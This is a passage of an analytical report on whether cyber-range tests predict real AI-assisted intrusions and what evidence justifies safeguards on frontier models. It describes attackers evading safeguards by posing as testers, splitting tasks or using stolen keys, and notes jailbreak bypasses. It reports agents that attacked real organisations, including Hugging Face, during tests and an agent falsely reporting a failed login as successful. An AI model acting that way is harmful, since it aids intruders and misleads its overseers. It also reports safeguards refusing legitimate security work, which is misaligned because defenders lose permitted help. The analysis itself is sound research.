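| XBOW on HackerOne, 2025 | XBOW's staff | Sometimes a login | No | Unknown | Unknown | Before each report | No | XBOW |
| University network, 2025 | Researchers | Student account | No | Staff watched but let agents continue | On | None, but staff could stop the agents | Partly | Lin and colleagues |
| The Last Ones, spring 2026 | AISI | Yes | Yes | None | Off | None | Yes | AISI |
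| Zero Energy, November 2026 | AISI | By accident | No | Automatic software only | Off | None | Yes | AISI |

A planted route makes a test easier than a real attack, because there is always a way in for the agent to find. *PACEbench* (2025), a test of practical hacking skills, calls this the "assumption of guilt". Real attackers don't know whether a given machine has any flaw, so they also need to decide when to give up.

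A model can fail one of AISI's ranges and still be good enough for attackers who supervise it. GTG-1002's operators could stop Claude from acting on a mistake by withholding approval, while the agents in the ranges had nobody to tell them they were on the wrong track.

AISI reports how many attempts failed, whereas Anthropic gave only approximate numbers, and press accounts of exploit_agent give none.

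None of these cases shows how an agent fares against a security team that is trying to remove it, so the agreement between the tests and the reports is not evidence that agents can beat such a team.

### Autumn 2025

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's report. In the report's exploitation example, Claude worked for one to four hours, roughly 4 to 15 times as long, and needed only a few minutes of an operator's attention.

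The attackers' model was probably weaker than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not name the model version in its report, but it detected the campaign in mid-September and banned accounts over the next ten days. It did not release Sonnet 4.5 until 29 September.

However, AISI's 16 minutes is the time an expert would need, while Anthropic's one to four hours is how long Claude ran. An agent can run for hours and achieve little if it issues many useless commands, as the unaided models did in the Carnegie Mellon tests. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long an expert would have needed for the work in its example.

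A model that succeeds at 80 percent of 16-minute tasks will also complete some much longer ones. The share depends on *b*, the steepness of the time-horizon curve. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 52 percent of one-hour tasks and 21 percent of four-hour tasks. If *b* is 2, those rates fall to 22 and 2 percent. AISI's post doesn't give a value for *b*.

At these rates, attacks on 30 targets would produce between about 15 successes and fewer than one. Anthropic's "handful" of successful intrusions is well inside that range, but so is almost any other number it could have reported. The 16-minute figure therefore neither supports nor contradicts the report.

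Other tests from the period are more informative. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, published in October 2025, reports a 50 percent success rate for Sonnet 4.5 on its cyber-range challenges. In Anthropic's own tests, at least one Claude model reached a critical asset in four of nine simulated networks. Models of that generation could break into some networks but not others, as the attackers did.

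The closest match to the reported campaign is the trial of ARTEMIS on a university's live network. ARTEMIS ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in the months before the campaign. It worked for hours without anyone directing its steps, and its better version submitted nine valid findings.

ARTEMIS also reported that a failed login had succeeded, the same kind of mistake the attackers' agent made. This part of Anthropic's account is more credible because an independent team found the same weakness.

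### Explanations for the long unattended runs

One possible explanation is that the attackers let Claude use far more than AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If each request contained 20,000 tokens (an invented figure), that limit would allow 125 requests, or about a minute of work at two requests per second. Claude made thousands of requests at the campaign's peak, though these went to several targets.

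But a larger token budget would probably have helped the attackers less than it helps people using current models, which make better use of extra tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 came out two months after the campaign, and even with 100 million tokens it completed only about 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, judging by AISI's comparison of it with GLM-5.2. More tokens can explain why Claude worked for so long, but are unlikely to explain how it completed whole intrusions.

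Human approval is a better explanation. An agent that gets each of five stages right 80 percent of the time completes the whole operation about one time in three. If a person notices each failure and has the agent retry that stage once, the success rate per stage rises to 96 percent, and the agent completes the operation 82 percent of the time (0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82) while still doing nearly all the work.

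Human intervention only helps if the person can recognise a failure and the agent's mistake hasn't already ruined the attack. Anthropic's report suggests that the operators had to check Claude's results carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that tests can understate the real risk when an AI system fails at something a person could easily handle.

The number of targets also matters. The attackers could fail against 25 organisations and still have a successful campaign, while a model that fails 25 of 30 attempts on a range looks unreliable.

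Some of GTG-1002's targets may also have had weak points, even though they included technology companies and government agencies, which one would expect to have good defences. A large organisation has many systems, and an attacker needs only one way in. According to Anthropic, Claude catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints on the targets' networks. If one service in a thousand has a usable flaw, an organisation with 300 services has about a 26 percent chance of having at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). Anthropic doesn't describe the victims' defences, so how much this contributed is unknown.

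Anthropic may also have overstated Claude's share of the work. The tests can't rule this out, because they measure how often an agent succeeds, not its share of a joint effort.

Human approval and the number of targets together explain most of the apparent conflict between the tests and the reports, even if Anthropic did not exaggerate. The scaffold must have helped too, since one made a large difference in the Carnegie Mellon tests.

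Anthropic's report fits what models could do at the time, but the tests could have contradicted it. If ARTEMIS had found nothing valid on the university network, it would be hard to believe that similar models broke into major companies a few months earlier or later. The results from the ranges would also be a strong reason to doubt the report if Anthropic had claimed that Claude breached most of its 30 targets without any human approval, but Anthropic's claims were more modest.

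### Autumn 2026

Zero Energy is the obvious test to compare with Google's November report, because AISI ran it in the same month. GPT-6.2 Astra beat that range in all 12 runs, and a model that can do that seems more than capable of what Google described.

However, the attackers can't have used GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI hadn't yet released it when AISI tested it, less than a week before Google published. Otto writes that exploit_agent combined frontier models with locally hosted ones, but doesn't name the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that, because AISI switched off the safeguards, its result doesn't show that someone with the public version could get into a real company.

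Google's report and Zero Energy also cover different parts of an intrusion. Google's claim goes only as far as initial access, whereas Zero Energy, because of its misconfigured router, mostly measured what agents do after that. GPT-6.2 Astra could have done very well on Zero Energy and been poor at writing exploits from patches, or the reverse, though neither seems likely.

Tests of exploit writing are more relevant. In BountyBench, agents were much better at exploiting flaws that had been described to them than at finding flaws themselves. A patch gives an attacker much of the information in such a description. By July 2026, leading models were writing full exploits for about half of the browser flaws in ExploitBench. In August, defenders used language models to write working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day.

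These results make Google's account very plausible. Models could already do each part of what exploit_agent was built to do, and connecting the parts is ordinary programming. At least one criminal was likely to have tried it by November.

The tests don't show how often exploit_agent succeeded, whether it carried out the thefts whose proceeds were on its server, or which of its models did the difficult work. Knowing which models did that work would help show how much an attacker depends on closed models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, wrote no full exploits in ExploitBench, but flaws in web applications are often much easier to exploit than flaws in a browser.

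In published tests, no open-weight model had come close to writing new browser exploits or taking over a hardened network. Google's report does not describe an agent doing either with only open-weight models, so it does not conflict with these results.

Other cases in the report involve less autonomy, so they need less support from tests. According to Riley, attackers used open-source agent software to automate separate steps of live intrusions, including one in the US aerospace sector. Another attacker used such software from late August to early October to scan many organisations in Asia for flaws. Models had been able to do this kind of work in tests for at least a year.

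The ranges that start the agent inside a network better match the six-hour credential theft that Google reported in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke in before setting the agents to work, so it is sometimes realistic for a test to give an agent its initial access.

### What the tests missed

Invented results barely matter in a capture-the-flag test, because the scoring software rejects a made-up flag and the agent loses only time. An attacker has no such software for most of an agent's claims, so someone has to try each supposed password and read each supposed secret. Acting on a false one may alert the victim. Success rates on ranges are a poor measure of how much work an agent creates for its operators. The university trial and XBOW's record on HackerOne are more useful, because people had to judge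 what the agents reported.

Testers also assign the agent's target. Extortionists and other criminals can look for whoever is easiest to attack, so the average success rate matters less to them than the number of weak victims they can find. GTG-50014 took data from thousands of customers through two software providers, a number nobody would have predicted from an agent's score on a single network. A test could measure how well an agent finds weak victims by giving it a thousand simulated organisations, only a few of them vulnerable, and counting how many it breaches in a week.

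Real attackers also have to get access to a model. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's operators claimed to be security-firm employees testing defences, and that they split the attack into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 report used stolen access keys. Evaluators who switch off the safeguards skip this stage, so their tests leave out one of the things that can stop an attacker.

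The tests also leave out teamwork. GTG-1002's operators could use Claude's notes to take over from each other. An agent in a range normally works alone until the budget runs out, so no test in the table measures whether its notes would be useful to someone else.

Making tests more realistic can be dangerous. The AISI agents that acted against real people and organisations in summer 2026 had internet access because real attackers have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access and introduced live monitoring before it resumed most of them. These precautions are necessary, but tests with restricted access may understate what a criminal's agent can do, because that agent can look up anything.

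### Whether test scores predict attacks

Ideally, researchers would record the test scores of many models, count the attacks people carried out with each model over the following year, and see whether the scores predicted the harm. The closest published work mostly explains why this is difficult or tries to improve the tests.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of both benchmarks and incidents, treats capability measures as complementary evidence and cautions that they do not estimate how likely real autonomous incidents are. AISI similarly writes that its results do not show how well the models will perform against "defended, real-world systems".

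The data on attacks are a large part of the problem, since the published accounts of GTG-1002 and exploit_agent don't identify the exact models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that incident reports rarely make it possible to say with confidence whether a trend in attacks is due to AI or to something unrelated.

Safeguards would distort a comparison of test scores with misuse even if the data were perfect. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are better at hacking than its others, but they have stronger safeguards, and the company found no one using them for malicious hacking. A researcher who compared scores with misuse across Anthropic's models might conclude that more capable models are safer. To avoid this mistake, they would have to compare models that are equally easy for attackers to use, such as open-weight ones.

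It is easier to check whether one test predicts the results of a more realistic test. Neither GPT-5's scores on CTF tasks nor Incalmo's success on simulated networks was a good predictor of performance in the university trial, which used a live network with its owner's permission. Tests that don't predict results there are unlikely to predict the results of unauthorized attacks.

Some researchers are trying to build tests that would predict better. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses flaws with no specific public solution, so that a model can't score well by remembering or looking up the answer. It also cites Happe and Cito, who reviewed 19 studies and recommended stronger testbeds, baselines and metrics.

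Irregular bases *CyScenarioBench* on real incidents. The firm extracts the decisions and constraints the attackers faced and builds new simulated organisations around them, with monitoring tools that react and simulated employees who can be deceived. Because the scenarios are new and private, models can't have memorised them, whereas they may have memorised the Equifax copy. Irregular concedes that simulations cannot fully reproduce real defences and human behaviour, and that its benchmark doesn't yet fully cover several agents working together, which is how GTG-1002's scaffold worked.

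After Anthropic's announcement, Unit 42 built a system of several agents to test the claims. According to Security Buzz's *What Zealot Reveals About AI's Cloud Offensive Capabilities*, the team saw a "reality gap" between the discussion of AI hacking and the evidence for it in live cloud environments. Each agent handles a phase of the intrusion, much as GTG-1002's scaffold divided its work. Such an experiment can show whether an attack like the reported one is feasible, but not whether the reported one happened as described.

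The timing of real attacks is a rough check on how well the tests predict them. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, open-weight models with similar abilities would be available to anyone between August and November. The NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, often with open-weight models, and Google announced its first case of automated exploitation in November.

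The match is suggestive, but matches are easy to find in hindsight, and the attacks the NCSC described were much less sophisticated than what The Last Ones requires. GTG-1002 also broke into companies seven months before any model completed that range, so attackers with good operators don't have to wait for a model that can complete it.

A prediction made in advance would be more convincing. If the same lag holds, an open-weight model that can beat Zero Energy should appear between about March and June 2027. If attackers are using such models to take over hardened networks unattended by the end of that year, the ranges will have been a useful early warning. If the models are available by then but no such attacks have occurred, either the ranges overstate what agents can do against real defences, or attackers have easier ways to get what they want.

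## What evidence would justify stricter safeguards

Developers can't wait until the end of 2027 to learn whether simulated networks predict real attacks, because they have to choose the safeguards for each model before they release it. The argument for blocking most offensive security work by default has six premises:

- Models can complete serious intrusions with little human help.
- They can do this against targets with ordinary defences.
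- Attackers achieve more with these models than with the tools they already have.
- Attackers who lose access would not simply switch to an equally good open-weight model.
- The safeguards would stop them.
- The harm avoided would exceed the cost to defenders.

Most evidence bears on only one or two of these. A model that compromises a test network in every trial may still be of little use to attackers who can't get past its filters, and a real attack that used AI may have succeeded without the AI contributing anything.

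Evidence that AI makes human attackers much more productive could also justify stricter safeguards, even if no model ever finishes an intrusion by itself. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

### Intrusions against ordinary defences

Tests on simulated networks, with safeguards off, are the best evidence that models can complete intrusions, because the evaluator knows that nobody helped and counts the failures. The 23 successful runs on Zero Energy leave little doubt that models can do this on simulated networks. CTF scores are much weaker evidence because they test skills separately. GTG-1002 is also weak evidence, since the campaign might have stalled without its operators' approvals.

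To show that agents can beat ordinary defences, a test needs defenders who investigate alerts while keeping the business running and who don't know when the attack is coming. Zero Energy, the experiments with AI defenders and the university trial each failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

The intrusion at Hugging Face is unusual evidence because the target was a real company and no human attacker chose it. The agents broke in while running a cyber test for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident is good evidence of what unrestricted agents can do to a real target, but almost no evidence of how well the safeguards on public models work. It is also a single success, so it doesn't show whether Hugging Face was a typical target.

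### How much one piece of evidence should change a belief

A test against defended targets would be worth more than another field report, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone is 30 percent confident that agents can complete intrusions against targets with ordinary defenses. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

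A field report of a successful AI intrusion might have an 80 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and 50 percent if it is false, so it is 1.6 times as likely to appear if the claim is true. The 50 percent figure is high because attackers can look for badly defended victims, and nobody reports the failures. A success on a cyber range with competent human defenders might have an 80 percent chance if the claim is true but only 10 percent if it is false, so it is 8 times as likely if the claim is true.

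Field report: 0.43 × 1.6 ≈ 0.69, and 0.69 ÷ 1.69 ≈ 41%

Defended range: 0.43 × 8 ≈ 3.43, and 3.43 ÷ 4.43 ≈ 77%

Each calculation starts from 30 percent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both together raise the belief to about 85 percent.

It would take between four and five independent field reports to match the one test. Several reports from the same company are not independent, because the company finds its cases the same way each time, so the later ones should change the belief less.

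The test is also more informative if the agent fails. With these numbers, failure has a 20 percent chance if the claim is true and a 90 percent chance if it is false, so a failure would lower belief in the claim from 30 to about 9 percent.

Zero Energy should get a multiplier smaller than 8 because it had a misconfigured router and no human defenders. With a multiplier of 3, meaning its result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, belief in the claim would rise to 56 percent. Reasonable people can disagree about these multipliers, but stating them shows where they disagree.

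### Uplift depends on the comparison

Randomised trials provide the most direct evidence that attackers gain something from AI, because they have a comparison group. RAND's trial was too small to settle the question. Field reports show that attackers chose to use AI, but not what they would have achieved without it.

The answer also depends on what AI is compared with. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures uplift against a world without generative AI. When Anthropic rates a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), it compares the result with the tools available at the time, including other public models. It gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been a serious problem in December of that year, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

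A dispute in June 2026 showed how much the comparison matters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

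Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its models back on the market. But Amazon and the government had the original report and could repeat the comparison with other models.

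If Anthropic is right, the Amazon report was good evidence that a safeguard had failed but no evidence that attackers could gain anything from it. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, all to keep Fable 5 from doing something that weaker models would do anyway.

### Where blocked attackers go

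Whether attackers would switch to open-weight models depends partly on those models' abilities. The best evidence of these comes from giving open and closed models the same tasks, as AISI did when it estimated that open models lag by four to seven months. Attackers' logs can show whether they switch, though not always why, as with the DeepSeek user in Unit 42's case. Counts of banned accounts don't help, because a provider can't see where banned users go next.

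Attackers can also move to an older closed model. When Fable 5 blocked a request, Anthropic passed it to Opus 4.8, so people could still get whatever help Opus 4.8 could and would give. The block was therefore useful only to the extent that Opus 4.8 helped less than Fable 5 would have. This may partly explain why Anthropic found attackers using Opus but not Fable or Mythos.

If open models lag closed ones by a few months, safeguards on closed models mostly delay attackers. That delay is much more valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws.

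### Whether safeguards work

Evidence of whether the safeguards would stop anyone has to come from attempts to break them while they are on, or from incidents involving the public model. Tests with the safeguards switched off don't measure this.

In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt were independent, eight attempts would give them about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). In practice, attempts with the same trick tend to succeed or fail together. An intrusion also needs many answers, and OpenAI has other filters and monitors accounts, so an attacker who keeps trying may be banned before finishing.

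The kind of jailbreak matters more than the number. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. Someone with a universal jailbreak could use it throughout an intrusion. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thought making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

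Incidents such as GTG-1002 are good evidence that safeguards failed. A lack of incidents is less informative, because misuse that nobody notices looks the same as no misuse. A commentary on one of Anthropic's safety documents, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons that the company hadn't noticed earlier. Its finding that nobody used Fable or Mythos for malicious hacking is encouraging, but a similar gap in the cyber filters could have hidden such cases.

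### Harm avoided and cost to defenders

Test scores don't measure how much damage attackers would do or how much useful work the safeguards would block. Estimating the damage requires data on victims and losses, and a way to separate AI's contribution. The effect on defenders should be easier to measure, since developers could sample blocked requests and publish how many came from people doing legitimate work.

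Anthropic set Fable 5 to block high-risk work such as penetration testing, as well as a large fraction of requests it considered low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The company calls this additional blocking a safety margin. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones.

How confident one needs to be before restricting a model depends on the stakes. To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose a restriction costs defenders $50 million a month in blocked and delayed work. If agents can beat ordinary defences, unrestricted access would let attackers do an extra $400 million of damage a month, and safeguards would prevent 60 percent of it. If agents can't, there is no extra damage. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability *p* that they can satisfies

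*p* × 0.6 × 400 > 50

which means *p* must be above about 21 percent. The person who started at 30 percent should restrict the model before seeing any evidence. If the extra damage were only $100 million, *p* would have to exceed 83 percent. Neither the field report nor the defended test would then be enough alone, but the two together would be.

The time open-weight models take to catch up affects how long the restriction should last, but not this threshold. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, the safeguards prevent much less damage but still hinder defenders. The threshold doesn't change because the damage prevented and the burden on defenders both accumulate monthly.

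### What developers' rules count as a trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two relevant levels, High and Critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* explains that models at the High level could assist with complex intrusions or help develop zero-day exploits. OpenAI's rules do not allow the company to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The Critical level covers attacks on hardened systems carried out without human help. At that level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

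A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold, Cyber uplift level 1, if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company also sets lower alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model gets there. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level.

Google DeepMind's framework also allows for evidence that a capability test can't provide. When the company decides whether its safeguards are adequate, it may consider what other public models can do, how well protected they are, and how often people have misused comparable models. Field reports could therefore lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and a comparable model with weak safeguards could lead it to relax them. But outsiders can't easily predict or check the decision. A review of the framework,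 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of which is about hacking. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, one is about AI systems that might sabotage their users, and one is about automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed legally requiring developers to test for offensive cyber abilities. The company evidently takes the danger of hacking seriously, but its main safety policy doesn't specify what evidence of that danger would make it restrict a model.

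The Frontier Model Forum points out that many frameworks rely on words such as "significant" without defining them, and that nobody has settled how much evidence it takes to show that a model has crossed a threshold. GTG-1002 was a highly skilled, well-resourced group, and the Forum adds that the frameworks generally don't discuss thresholds for such attackers, although they may be able to do the most harm.

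METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a more measurable trigger. It is a sample policy for an imaginary developer and doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal one. Under this policy, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it solves half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours, at a cost no higher than an expert's. The developer must then verify the identity of customers who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

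Mythos Preview very probably crossed that line by spring 2026, since it completed all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. An advantage of the rule is that two evaluators could apply it and reach the same answer. But it measures only capability, so it would call for stricter safeguards even if an open-weight model could already do the same tasks.

### What they acted on in 2026

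On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Carvão calls the restricted release a departure from how companies had released such models (*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, 2026).

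Anthropic's reason was that the model had found thousands of serious zero-day flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all the flaws without human steering. This is strong evidence of uplift because people and existing tools had missed these flaws for years, but finding a flaw is only one part of an intrusion.

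OpenAI began its vetted programme in February, when it released the first model it treated as High. It had started preparing for such a model before it had proof that one had reached that level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes it as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November.

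OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states only that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities, but OpenAI still paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the vulnerabilities in that benchmark during training, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts also watched it build working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

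OpenAI released the model two days later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code but could not create exploits. A small group of testers could use the model for more advanced work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to vetted defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main evidence behind it | Premise it bears on most |
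|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Thousands of new flaws found | Uplift |
| June | US government controls exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One report of a bypass | Whether safeguards work |
| August | OpenAI tightens controls on Astra | Early tests that could not rule out Critical abilities | Capability |
| September | OpenAI releases Astra with advanced hacking work restricted | New exploits for hardened software | Capability and uplift |
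| November | Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations | About 60 percent fewer cyber blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2 | Cost to defenders |

The November split continued an arrangement that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The evidence in the table was a reason to loosen the filters within that arrangement, but not to create it.

None of these decisions rested mainly on a field report about criminals or spies. The closest case is a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes to the Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra. But the pause was meant to protect others from OpenAI's own agents during training and testing, not to prevent customers from misusing a finished model.

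### The case for acting before proof

Anthropic made the best-known version of this argument when it restricted Mythos Preview. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me".

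The argument is strong because the safeguards mostly provide delay. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, which is about as long as the open-weight lag. A developer that waited for someone to build a better range, with human defenders, might get better evidence just as an open-weight model with the same abilities appeared, too late to give defenders a head start.

Uplift trials have the same problem, since newer agents made RAND's results out of date within months.

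A developer can also loosen a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2's filters, but it can't undo thefts that happened while it waited for proof. This argument is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can quickly withdraw a hosted one, as Anthropic did in June.

### The case for waiting

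A restriction has immediate drawbacks, but its benefits depend on all the premises about attackers being true. Lin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Hugging Face all reported that models or their safeguards refused legitimate security work.

These researchers did not conclude that developers should remove the safeguards. But the Hugging Face incident shows that a block can help an attacker by slowing the victim's response. A comparison of the safeguards' harms and benefits should include this effect.

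Vetting reduces this burden for some defenders more than others. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that Mythos requires approval and a large budget, which widens the divide between "haves and have-nots in cybersecurity". Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* proposes building the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. That would help organisations that have no staff to apply for access, but not independent researchers who need to test unusual ideas with the model itself.

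Anthropic writes that the security community has long considered finding and responsibly disclosing flaws a net benefit, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers do. If that is still true when a model does the searching, blocking all such work would do more harm than good. But AI could change the balance by speeding up attackers more than the people who install patches. Google's exploit_agent, which was built to turn published fixes into attacks, is a reason to worry about this.

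Another argument for waiting is that attacks that work in tests may fail against a company that is paying attention. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* repeats a comment from Axios' December 2025 interview about OpenAI's models: "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." The models have improved greatly since then. Astra's results on Zero Energy make that claim hard to maintain for automatic protections, but no test has yet shown whether it still holds for a competent security team.

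The argument for waiting is most convincing for work that weaker models can already do, such as the demonstration in the Amazon report, and least convincing for writing new exploits for hardened software. Judging by Kimi K3's results in ExploitBench, attackers who lost access to the leading closed models in July had no equally good open-weight replacement.

With Fable 5, Anthropic similarly aimed to block only the search for flaws that other widely available models can't find. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a filter has to predict from the request alone what other models could do. What those models can find also changes with each release, so a developer that follows the rule should repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open-weight model appears, and stop blocking whatever that model can do equally well.
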